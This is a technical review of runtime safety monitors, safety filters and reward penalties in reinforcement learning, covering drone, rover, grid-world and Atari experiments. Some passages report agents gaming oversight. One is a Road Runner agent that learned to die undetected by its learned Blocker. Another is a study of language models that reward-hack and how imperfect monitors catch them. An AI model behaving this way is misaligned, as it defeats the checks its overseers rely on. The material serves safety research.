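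The paper nevertheless reports a precision of about 96% and a recall of 96.6% for the highway. Both figures are averages over the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, weighted by the number of episodes of each kind. Because 94% of the episodes were safe, a monitor that never warned would have an average recall of 94%. The paper also gives a more balanced score of 82%.

On average, the highway warnings came with 45% of the episode left, which was only about three steps. No warning triggered a response, so these tests don't show whether three steps, or one, would have been enough to avoid a collision.

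A stricter rule, which issues a warning only when the lower end of the confidence interval reaches 50%, removed all 11 false alarms on the cart task but cut the shortest lead time there from 67 steps to 8. On the highway, 38 false alarms remained under this rule, so the threshold was not the main problem.

Each prediction took a few milliseconds. Zolfagharian and colleagues did not compare their monitor with other published monitors. *EvoEye* (2026) tests its learned driving monitor more rigorously by comparing it with three existing monitors, including time to collision with a tuned threshold.

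### Forecasting the safety metric

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, predict the quantity in the safety rule itself. A journal published this study in 2025 too. One of its systems is a simulated taxiing aircraft with a camera-based neural network, like the one that He and colleagues monitored. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centre line, so the safety metric is

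distance from the centre line − 5 metres

Unlike robustness, this metric is negative while the aircraft is safe. The monitor uses recent values of the metric, the network's recent outputs, and conditions such as cloud cover to forecast a probability distribution for the metric at each of the next three seconds. The researchers assume a human needs at least three seconds to take over.

The monitor can then base its warning on the median of the distribution or on a more cautious value. Suppose the median forecasts for the next three seconds are −1.2, −0.8 and −0.4 metres. None reaches zero, so a monitor that uses the median gives no warning. Suppose also that the metric has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 metres in those same seconds. A monitor that uses these values gives a warning because two of them are above zero.

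Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 taxiing runs and tested a second rule, that the aircraft's heading must stay within 5 degrees of the centre line. For a lane-keeping car, they had only 175 short episodes. They trained each of four types of forecasting network 30 times. The table gives average results for the best type, a Temporal Fusion Transformer. Each pair shows the result for the median forecast first and the cautious forecast second. The counts refer to individual predictions, and each run contains many.

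| Rule | Missed violations | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's distance | 729 / 17 | 348 / 4,026 | 99.3% / 92.4% | 98.5% / over 99.9% |
| Aircraft's heading | 867 / 154 | 345 / 4,809 | 80.4% / 30.8% | 61.8% / 93.2% |
| Car's distance | 56 / 2 | 13 / 97 | 88.0% / 60.5% | 62.7% / 98.5% |

Results for the two aircraft rules show the base-rate effect. The cautious monitor raised similar numbers of false alarms on both, but its precision was 92% for distance and 31% for heading. A violation followed about 49,000 of the predictions for distance and about 2,300 of those for heading.

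Many of the distance violations were probably easy to predict. In many runs, the aircraft kept following an imaginary line more than 5 metres to the side as if it were the centre line, so it would still be out of bounds three seconds later. The study gives no separate figure for the first crossing of the limit, which is what matters for prevention. It also doesn't report whether the warnings came three seconds ahead or one.

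Sharifi and colleagues rank the networks by the F3 score, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall more weight:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

For the aircraft's heading, the cautious monitor scores 0.77 even though more than two thirds of its warnings are false. For distance, it scores 0.992 and a rival network scores 0.976, although the monitor missed 17 violations and the rival missed 1,038. The researchers acknowledge that the score can obscure such errors.

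The best network took about 2 milliseconds per forecast, compared with a limit of 10 milliseconds per control cycle in a race for driverless cars. But the network ran on a data-centre processor, and a computer on board an aircraft may well be slower.

### How interventions hide the outcome

In both studies the systems kept running after a warning, so the researchers could tell whether the warning was correct. A safety filter removes this evidence. If it brakes and the car stops short of the wall, nobody can tell whether the policy would have braked on its own a moment later.

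Suppose a filter stops every flagged episode in the earlier example. Its log then contains 590 interventions and 5 violations, but doesn't show how many interventions prevented a violation. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 590, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. The monitor's true precision is 16%, but an engineer would get 100% by counting every intervention as a success, or 0% by counting only warnings followed by a violation.

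One solution is to replay the situation in a simulator without the intervention. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues did this for simulated robot arms in *RESCUE* (2026). They saved the complete state of the robot and its policy every few steps, restored it later, and ran it forward many times, either letting the policy continue or first carrying out a scripted recovery. They ran 128,340 of these continuations.

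For one policy, they examined 66 failed attempts. Only 14 contained a saved state from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if left to continue. With the scripted recovery as an option, 34 did. Whether a warning comes too late thus depends on what the system can do in response. When the only option was to continue, every monitor they tested gave more than half of its warnings after the last saved state with at least an even chance of success.

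They also calculated whether stopping and restarting the task after a warning saved time overall. With one of the monitors, stopping a failing attempt early saved about 0.09 times the cost of a reset, while interrupting a good attempt cost about 1.24 resets. The monitor caught 88% of failures, and 13.7% of attempts failed, so it could afford a false-alarm rate of about

(0.137 / 0.863) × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

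Its actual rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening. The usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the monitors showed no benefit over never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons on the two main test sets and a weakened policy. All the failures here were timeouts. Preventing a crash would be far more valuable than preventing a timeout, so a monitor on a car could tolerate many more false alarms.

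The accuracy of a replay depends on the simulator. In driving, a common shortcut is to replay recorded traffic, which cannot react when the car does something new. *AETHER* (2026) compared recorded traffic with simulated traffic that reacts. The reactive traffic led to about 28 fewer collisions per 100 episodes, counting only those that were not the car's fault. Almost all such collisions with recorded traffic were rear-end collisions. An engineer who used recorded traffic to judge a filter's warnings could credit the filter with preventing collisions that would never have happened.

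A monitor can also record its warnings without interrupting the system, as in the SMARLA tests. This reveals the outcome of every warning but gives no protection. Testing this way on a real road requires a safety driver, whose interventions again hide some outcomes. It also takes many runs, since 10,000 episodes yield only about 100 violations if 1% are unsafe.

A third approach is to run the policy without the filter in a separate set of episodes and count the violations. If 10,000 unfiltered episodes contain 100 violations and 10,000 similar filtered ones contain 5, the filter prevented about 95. If it intervened 590 times, about 16% of those interventions were necessary, although the comparison doesn't show which ones. The comparison also counts any violations that the backup controller causes.

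*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison before switching on interventions for software agents. If an intervention rescues a share r of the tasks that would have failed and ruins a share d of those that would have succeeded, it helps only when the failure rate is above

d / (r + d)

With r = 30% and d = 10%, intervening does more good than harm only if the agent fails in more than 25% of tasks. The paper suggests a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, which may be enough for an agent that fails often. If 1% of episodes are unsafe, a pilot of that size would contain an average of at most one violation, too few to estimate r.

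## Turning warnings into penalties

The simplest way to train a policy on a monitor's warnings is to reduce its reward whenever the monitor gives one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write this as a general formula:

new reward = task reward − weight × penalty

If a safety filter is running, the task reward depends on the action the system carried out, while the penalty depends on the action the policy proposed. When the car's policy proposes to accelerate and the filter brakes instead, the policy receives the reward for braking minus a penalty for proposing to accelerate. The designer has to decide what the penalty measures and how much weight to give it.

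### What the penalty measures

A fixed penalty charges the same amount for every warning. It suits actions that have no size, such as "move forward" or "toggle the switch", but it doesn't tell the learner how unsafe a proposal was. If actions are numbers, the penalty can instead depend on how much the filter had to change them. Take the car at 10.5 metres from the line and 10 m/s, where a minimal-correction filter requires braking at about 2.5 m/s²:

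| Proposed action | Correction (m/s²) | Fixed penalty | Squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Coast | 2.5 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 4.5 | 1 | 20.25 |

Under the fixed penalty, a policy that changes from accelerating to braking gently gains nothing until it brakes hard enough to satisfy the filter. The squared correction falls with every improvement, so it guides the learner toward harder braking. This works less well with a simplex filter, which always brakes at the full 5 m/s² when it intervenes. The correction is then 2.6 m/s² for a proposal to brake at 2.4 m/s², but drops to zero for a proposal of 2.5 m/s².

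A monitor can also supply the reward directly. *RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) connects a run-time monitor to a standard reinforcement learning toolkit. Its sample settings give a reward of 1 for "true", −1 for "false", and 0 for both undecided verdicts. An invariant's verdict never becomes "true", so under these settings an invariant can produce only zeros and penalties, and the task needs a separate reward.

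The experiment used a pendulum that the agent must swing upright. The monitor gave a reward of +1 when the pendulum was within 0.5 radians of vertical and −1 otherwise. With this reward, an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, reached an average return of about 130 in under 250,000 steps, compared with 300,000 steps for the toolkit's own reward. Two other algorithms reached 150 in under 20,000 steps, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the choice of reward. The monitor checked only the current angle, so the experiment did not test predicted violations.

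The reward can also stay low for the rest of the run once the system has broken an invariant. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) does this with a fixed value of zero or less that overrides all other rewards, so a driverless car that runs a red light can't make up for it by arriving early. The size of the loss depends on the task, because the agent loses whatever reward it could still have earned. But a second red light brings no further penalty. A value of zero can also encourage violations if the task subtracts reward for time taken, because an agent that is unlikely to reach its goal can stop the deductions by breaking the rule.

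Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors can output a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. For example, in a pole-balancing task with a limit of 0.209 radians, a tilt of 0.05 radians scores 0.76. These graded monitors led to higher task completion than true-or-false monitors in 11 of 12 simulated tasks. The largest difference was in swinging up a two-part pendulum, where completion was 95% with graded monitors and 5% with true-or-false ones. However, hand-written rewards did better than the graded monitors in 9 of the 12 tasks. The main results cover task completion and learning speed but don't count violations separately, so they don't establish that keeping the reward low makes a policy safer.

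### When a penalty changes the best policy

Changing the rewards to help an agent learn is called reward shaping. It can go wrong: Mallozzi and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded only for moving in the right direction may learn to go in circles. As Adalat and Belardinelli recall, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward has the form

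γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, s is the present state and s′ is the next one. Suppose Φ is −1 within a metre of a parked lorry and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). A car then loses a point when it comes within a metre of the lorry and regains it when it moves away. These changes add up to zero over every complete trip past the lorry, so the ranking of routes stays the same. With discounting, the individual amounts change but still cancel.

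This kind of shaping can speed up learning, but it can't change which policy is best. If squeezing past the lorry earned the most points before, it still does. A safety penalty usually has to make the unsafe policy worse than a safe one, so the system must not get the lost points back. The designer then has to decide how large the penalty should be.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) answers this for a simple case. An unsafe state is treated as a trap in which the agent receives −C at every step for ever. Suppose an unsafe action leads into the trap within H steps, and ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. At best, the unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on. At worst, a safe action earns r_min for ever. The safe action is always better if

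C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the penalty C must exceed 12 if the trap is 50 steps away, 1.8 if it is 20 away, and only 0.05 if it is one away. Early warnings therefore allow much smaller penalties. If the monitor applies the penalty as soon as a crash becomes inevitable, the delay before the crash no longer discounts it.

The formula requires knowledge of H and the range of rewards. *ROSARL* (2023), from the University of the Witwatersrand, instead has the agent estimate a penalty while it learns the task. It aims for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimise the probability of reaching unsafe states, whatever the task rewards are. This penalty depends on how well the agent can control where it goes and how long it takes to get from one state to another. According to the paper, a smaller penalty may leave the agent unsafe, and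 a larger one slows learning.

### The WiseML experiment

Mallozzi and colleagues tested WiseML in 2019 on randomly generated grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner and has to go through a door into a second room to reach the opposite corner. A quarter of the free cells contain water, which kills the agent and ends the episode. The agent sees only a 7×7 area around it, and while the light is off it can't see hazards in the next room.

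The researchers used 30 grids at each of five sizes. On each of these 150 grids, they trained the same agent ten times with WiseML and ten times without it, for 3,000 runs in total. A run counted as converged if the agent reached the goal, its number of steps stabilized, its predictions of future reward were accurate and its average return was positive. Each run had a step limit, which ranged from 490,000 on the smallest grids to 2.25 million on the largest.

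| Grid size | Converged with WiseML | Converged without | Average speed-up with WiseML | Deaths per run without WiseML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 96% | 78% | 46% | 4,484 |
| 9×9 | 91% | 48% | 39% | 8,302 |
| 11×11 | 81% | 33% | 42% | 5,970 |
| 13×13 | 55% | 9% | 41% | 2,664 |
| 15×15 | 66% | 2% | 55% | 3,053 |

No agent with WiseML died. This follows almost directly from the design, as long as the monitor recognises water without error. The very large difference in convergence is more informative. The last two columns cover only runs that converged. On the largest grids, only six of the 300 unprotected runs converged, so the 55% speed-up is based on very little data.

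The experiment does not show how much the penalties contributed, because WiseML did three things at once:

- It blocked steps into water and other violations.
- It carried out useful actions for the agent. When the agent faced a closed door or an unlit light switch, WiseML enforced the "toggle" action.
- It subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each attempted violation.

The second mechanism performs part of the agent's task, although Mallozzi and colleagues describe the invariants as unrelated to it. The agent has to open the door to reach the goal, and it needs the light to see the water beyond the door. Blocking also keeps episodes going, whereas an unprotected agent returns to the start every time it dies and may hardly ever get near the goal on a large grid.

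WiseML has a setting in which a monitor changes the reward without blocking anything. The researchers could have used it to separate the effect of changing the reward from the effect of blocking, but they enforced every invariant in the experiment.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests what blocking can do by itself. Its method calculates the risk of every action before training and removes the risky ones from the agent's choices. In a grid with lava, protected agents earned high rewards early and had only a few violations. The unprotected agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In a second task, where an adversary hunts the agent, the unprotected agent never learned to avoid capture. Much of WiseML's advantage could therefore have come from blocking.

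### Why blocking and charging differ

WiseML's rewards make the difference easy to calculate. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for dying, −0.005 for each step and −0.1 for each attempted violation. One violation therefore costs as much as 20 steps. Imagine a safe route of 60 steps and a shortcut of 30 steps that breaks a rule once without killing the agent, for example by entering a dark room:

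| Choice | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 10 − 60 × 0.005 | 9.70 |
| Shortcut, penalty only | 10 − 30 × 0.005 − 0.1 | 9.75 |
| Attempted shortcut, blocked, then safe route | 10 − 60 × 0.005 − 0.1 | 9.60 |

If the monitor only penalizes the violation, the shortcut is the better choice, and a perfectly trained agent will always take it. If the monitor also blocks the shortcut, the agent receives the 0.1 penalty and still has to take the long route. Even a tiny penalty is then enough to deter the agent, because attempting the violation no longer brings any benefit.

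The 20-step threshold also doesn't account for discounting. With γ = 0.99, arriving two steps earlier on a 60-step route raises the value of the final reward by about 0.11, so the agent gains from a violation even if it saves only two steps.

### Ending the episode at the warning

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) proved a formal version of this point about blocking in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Their method, SAILR, estimates the risk of a violation if the system takes the proposed action once and the backup controller then takes over, and subtracts the risk if the backup acts straight away. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the backup intervenes.

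For example, if accelerating once would lead to a 12% risk and braking immediately to a 3% risk, the difference is 9 percentage points. A filter with a threshold of 5 points would intervene. If the risk is 60% either way, the filter leaves the policy in control because the backup would be no safer.

The real system then continues under the backup, but the learner's episode ends immediately with a penalty. The learner loses all later rewards, so it can never gain by triggering an intervention. Wagener and colleagues prove that under this scheme any penalty above zero makes every optimal policy avoid interventions. The result requires that task rewards are never negative and that every state in which the filter rejects some action also offers one it accepts. A policy that proposes a rejected action could then always do better by choosing an accepted one.

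The second condition fails if the monitor warns too late. Suppose a move earns 1 point but leads to a state in which the filter rejects everything, while the alternative earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the move is worth 1 − 0.9 × penalty, so it remains the best choice for any penalty below 1.11. If the dead end comes 20 steps after the move, the penalty has to exceed 8.2. No single value is large enough for every problem, and very large penalties make the learner's estimates unstable.

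Real training never finds the exact optimum. If the learned policy falls short of it by ε, and P is the probability that the best policy for the task would trigger the filter, the paper proves two limits:

return lost ≤ (penalty + 1/(1 − γ)) × P + ε

extra risk without the filter ≤ ε / penalty

A larger penalty tightens the limit on risk but loosens the limit on lost return. With ε = 0.05, the extra risk can be up to 50 percentage points for a penalty of 0.1 and up to 5 percentage points for a penalty of 1.

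The experiments tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One was a point robot that earns rewards for circling quickly but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The other was a two-legged runner, called the "half-cheetah", that must keep part of its body within a certain height range. SAILR had far fewer violations in training than three methods that learn under a limit on expected violations, and on the half-cheetah it had fewer by orders of magnitude. SAILR's final return on the half-cheetah was similar to that of one of these methods. With larger penalties, the half-cheetah learned to act safely sooner and its final policies were safer, but their return was lower.

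The results also depended on how far ahead the filter looked. A filter that checked only the next step prevented all violations in training, but unless the penalty was fairly large, the trained policy was unsafe once the researchers removed the filter. With a filter that planned 16 steps ahead, any penalty above zero was enough to make the policy safe without it. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the one-step filter sometimes left no acceptable action, which is the case their theorem excludes.

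### Penalising corrections on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the parts separately, which the WiseML study had not done. They trained a policy to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone, around a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the filter would repeatedly correct a policy that followed the path exactly. They tried every combination of three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising the squared correction, and starting each episode from a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe.

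Filtering reduced violations during training to almost none. The penalty raised the return and made the flight smoother. Safe starting states sped up learning considerably. Combining all three gave the best return and the fewest violations.

The researchers then varied the weight of the penalty and compared the full method with training without a filter, in which the drone received a fixed penalty for each actual violation. They measured the returns below with the filter on, and the maximum was 250. In the last column, lower numbers mean less chattering.

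| Training method | Return | Training steps with a violation | Chattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 82.8% | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 67.0% | 4.7 |
| No filter, penalty 1 | 199.1 | 74.5% | 3.2 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 0.23% | 9.4 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 0.22% | 7.5 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 3.8 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 0.22% | 3.0 |

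The few violations with the filter occurred because the researchers had softened its limits so that it could always find a solution. Changing the penalty's weight did not affect these violations, so safety during training came from the filter, while the penalty affected the style of flying. Return was only 2% higher than with the best unfiltered method, a much smaller difference than the variation between flights.

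Policies trained with filtering and safe starts needed far less experience than those trained the standard way. They reached 80% of their final return ten times faster and passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so the saving matters most when experience is hard to collect, as on a real drone.

The team also tested policies trained in simulation on a real Crazyflie, with five flights per method. The filtered method's best return was 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for training without a filter or penalty. But a plain penalty of 1 per violation, without a filter, reached 312 and gave smoother flight than any of the filtered policies. The filtered method's main advantage was again in training, where it reduced violations from 48% of steps to between 3% and 12%, depending on the weight, compared with 14% for the plain penalty.

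### Newer variants

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) also varied the weight of a penalty on several simulated tasks. Adding the penalty reduced the average number of interventions from 170 to between 0.5 and 51 on one task, and from 200 to between 64 and 162 on another. Results differed greatly between runs, so a weight that works well on one task may not work well on another.

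*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts from the reward the unsquared distance between the proposed and filtered actions, which penalizes small corrections relatively more than squaring would. It also keeps two records of each step. The policy learns from the action it proposed, because the penalty refers to that action. A separate model of the system learns from the action the system carried out, because that action caused the next state.

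A penalty in the reward still requires the learner to learn by trial and error which actions the filter would accept. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead adds a term to the training objective that grows with the gap between the policy's action and the filtered one. Because the filter is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate how to adjust the policy to close the gap. This method needs a filter built to be differentiable, whereas a reward penalty works with any filter.

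Developers now use similar penalties to train language models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies models that earn rewards by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of solving the task. It compares a fixed penalty for flagged answers, a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, and screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the policy update. The alarm threshold for the fixed penalty is set at a 5% false-alarm rate.

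In its coding tasks, the study gives a correct solution 3 points and tries penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points. If a cheating solution also gets the 3 points and the monitor always catches it, cheating still earns 1.5 points with the smallest penalty and nothing with a penalty of 3. But if the monitor catches only 60% of cheating, cheating earns an average of 1.2 points with a penalty of 3, and only the penalty of 6 makes the average negative. The penalty therefore has to be larger when the monitor misses violations, but a larger penalty also takes away more points for each false alarm.

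### Excessive caution

If the penalty for a warning is large enough, the best policy may be to do nothing. Suppose a car earns 10 points for a trip and nothing for staying parked, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of safe trips. With a penalty of 100 points, a safe trip is worth 5 points on average. With a penalty above 200, the average is negative, so the car scores higher by staying parked, even if it would never have crashed.

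A policy can also become too cautious without any false alarms. Early in training, almost everything it tries leads to a penalty, and it may learn to avoid moving before it has reached the goal. In the simulated drone tests, training without a filter failed to converge when the penalty for each violation was above 1. With the filter, training still converged at a penalty of 100, but the return dropped from 214 to 202, about the level of a policy trained with no safety measures. That policy also flew the most smoothly, so a designer who looked only at chattering or interventions would have chosen the most cautious policy.

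If the agent can end an episode early, large penalties can encourage unsafe behavior. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards when training a safety filter, partly to stop it from ending episodes early to escape future penalties. For example, an agent that expects ten more penalties of 1 point each does better by crashing immediately if the penalty for crashing is only 5 points.

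Some systems may not need a penalty. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained inside a safety filter, with rewards for the task alone, can still perform as well as the best safe policy. The filter must stay on after training and must not block actions that the best safe policy needs. A designer who meets both conditions can rely on the filter for safety and use a small penalty only to make the system run more smoothly. A penalty matters more when the policy must eventually run without the filter, although it may not be enough to keep the policy from depending on the filter.

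## Retraining on the cases a monitor flags

Besides adding a penalty to the reward, engineers can save the situations that a monitor flags and use them as training examples. Hamilton and colleagues treat this as a separate category of safe learning and note that most papers in it retrain an agent that already performs well. The saved examples then focus the training on the few situations that the agent still handles badly.

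### Monitoring a learned barrier function

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) apply this idea in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* to systems that engineers can run and observe but whose equations are unknown. They start with a policy and a barrier function h, two neural networks trained together using an existing method. If h met all its conditions in every state, it would prove the policy safe. A learned h usually violates a condition somewhere, and without the equations nobody can check every state, so the researchers check the states that come up in runs.

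Their checking monitor flags a state in any of these cases:

- The state is unsafe.
- A run starts there and h is negative.
- h is negative at any later point.
- h is zero or more, but is falling faster than h per second.

For the last case, the monitor compares two successive observations. If h drops from 2.0 to 1.9 in a tenth of a second, it is falling at 1 per second, which is within the limit of 2. If it drops to 1.7, it is falling at 3 per second, and the monitor flags the state. The system may not be in danger at that moment, because the fault can be in either h or the policy.

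Yu and colleagues also built a predictive monitor, which estimates three times: until the system reaches an unsafe state, until h becomes negative, and until h falls too fast. Each estimate is the shortest time in which the system could get there, given a limit on its acceleration. The monitor warns if an estimate is below a threshold that the user chooses. (The paper's formula prints this inequality the other way round, but in the experiments the highest thresholds produced the most warnings, which fits the description in the text.)

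Suppose the car is 15 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 10 m/s, and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². At full acceleration it would hit the wall in about 1.2 seconds, so a monitor with a 2-second threshold gives a warning. But full braking would still stop the car 5 metres short. This kind of warning means only that a violation is possible within the threshold time, not that one is likely.

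### The repair algorithm

The repair works the same way with either monitor:

1. Run the system from many randomly chosen starting states, and save every state that the monitor flags.
2. Sort the saved states into three sets: starting states, unsafe states, and states where h is zero or more.
3. Retrain both networks on these sets to reduce the loss below.
4. Repeat until the monitor finds no more violations.

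The loss has one term for each condition on a barrier function:

loss = average of max(−h, 0) over the starting states
+ average of max(h, 0) over the unsafe states
+ average of max(−(rate of change of h) − h, 0) over the states where h ≥ 0

A state that meets a term's condition adds nothing to that term, and any other state adds the size of its violation. An unsafe state where h is 0.5 adds 0.5 to its term's average. The state where h fell from 2.0 to 1.7 adds 3 − 2 = 1. Training can remove that violation by changing h, or by changing the policy so that the system moves differently. The other two terms depend only on h, so only the third term trains the policy. Engineers can also keep the policy fixed and repair only h.

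### What the repair achieved

The main test was a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones on fixed routes. Its policy received the positions of the eight nearest drones. The researchers monitored 1,000 runs of two minutes each, retrained the networks, and averaged the results over 50 further runs. They compared their monitors with a baseline that saved only states in which a violation had already happened. The safety rate is the share of time the drone spent outside the unsafe set. The predictive monitor's three thresholds are in the same order as above: unsafe state, negative h, and h falling too fast.

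| Monitor used for retraining | Violations found | Safety rate | Time with h ≥ 0 | Time with h not falling too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Actual violations only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Checking | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Predictive (0, 0, −1) | 146 | 99.06% | 100% | 90.11% |
| Predictive (0, 1, −5) | 355 | 98.67% | 100% | 90.12% |
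| Predictive (2, 2, 0) | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

In a two-minute run, the original policy spent about 7 seconds in unsafe states. Retraining on actual violations reduced this to 4 seconds, and retraining with the checking monitor, which tracks the barrier function, reduced it to 1 second.

Prediction added very little to this. The checking monitor had the highest safety rate, and the predictive monitor did slightly better only on the barrier function. A negative estimate means the system has already violated the invariant, so the version with thresholds of 0, 0 and −1 gives no advance warning, yet it did about as well as the version that warns two seconds ahead. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

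Early warnings may have made no difference because a state flagged while it still satisfies all the conditions adds nothing to the loss at the start of retraining. The algorithm as printed also discards flagged states where h is negative but which are neither unsafe nor starting states, although these near misses are among the most useful cases a monitor can find.

The violation counts are also hard to reconcile. The checking monitor flags every unsafe state that the baseline flags, and other states too, so on the same runs it should have found more violations instead of fewer.

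The second test used a simulated ship on a river with 32 other ships. Its policy was already safe almost all the time, so the researchers repaired only the barrier function. They monitored 15,000 runs for the first round of repair and 20,000 more for the second. Afterwards, they found far fewer violations of the barrier conditions.

Yu and colleagues also plotted the predictive monitor's estimates for individual runs. In these plots, h was heading below zero before the vehicle reached an unsafe state, so the warning can come early. But a few runs aren't enough to establish how often the monitor would miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

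The method doesn't guarantee that the repaired policy is correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it could even be worse than the original, though this never happened in their experiments. They recommend the method for policies that already have a safety rate of at least 90%. Stopping when the monitor finds no more violations doesn't ensure safety either. After 1,000 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

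### Retraining while the backup is in control

The drone was retrained between batches of runs, and no filter prevented collisions during the runs. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the policy during operation, while a backup controller keeps the system safe. In the original simplex design, the backup keeps control after it intervenes until somebody switches the policy back on, and the policy does not learn from its mistake.

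In the neural version, a program simulates one step of the blocked action and stores the estimated outcome with a large penalty. While the backup is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions, but the system does not execute them. The program simulates and scores these in the same way, and the learning algorithm trains on the results together with the original training data. Control returns to the policy once the system is far enough from danger.

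Phan and colleagues chose not to train on the backup's actions, because the policy would learn to imitate the backup and might perform its task worse. In a later design with a similar retraining module, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), the backup's actions are the preferred training data because recording them requires no simulation.

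One test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles while staying at least 0.2 metres from each. The rover could travel at up to 0.8 m/s and brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed at most 0.2 metres to stop. Adding these two distances and a centimetre for gaps between its sensors gave a threshold of 0.41 metres. When the rover was at full speed, the backup took over if the next step would bring it within that distance of an obstacle. Control returned to the policy at 0.81 metres, and the gap between the two thresholds prevented rapid switching.

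After 5 million steps of ordinary training, the researchers ran the rover 10,000 times with the filter on. The backup took over in 456 of these runs, for about 71,000 steps in total, and each of those steps produced one retraining update. The researchers then tested the policy without the filter from 1,000 starting points, ending a run as soon as the policy proposed an action the filter would have blocked.

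| Retraining updates | Runs ended by an unsafe proposal | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped much more than another 3 million steps of ordinary training, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, which makes the task easier to learn. Phan and colleagues report that the policy also performed well, though not perfectly, when the obstacles were rearranged.

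A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose dangerously, and the controller can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the backup turns off the pump. The researchers deliberately stopped the initial training early, which left a lot of room for improvement. The initial policy proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained policy did so in none. During retraining, the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

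The filter's model also produces the training examples. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, the filter lets dangerous actions through and the policy receives no penalty for them.

### Learning from human interventions

For some rules, nobody can write a formula, but a person can recognise a violation when it is about to happen. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used a person as the monitor and then trained a program to take over. Their agents learned to play three Atari video games, in each of which the researchers declared one outcome a catastrophe:

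- In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action by the agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network, the "Blocker", then learned from the person's recorded decisions which actions to block, and replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

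There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001 with it.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to get itself killed undetected by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The agent scores more points on the first level than on the second, and dying at the right moment lets it repeat the first, so deaths that the Blocker missed could raise its score. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

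Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them. Agents trained this way had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped having them. In Pong, the researchers traced the problem to forgetting: an agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone no longer gets any examples of it, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers switched off learning and had the agent always choose its preferred action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions.

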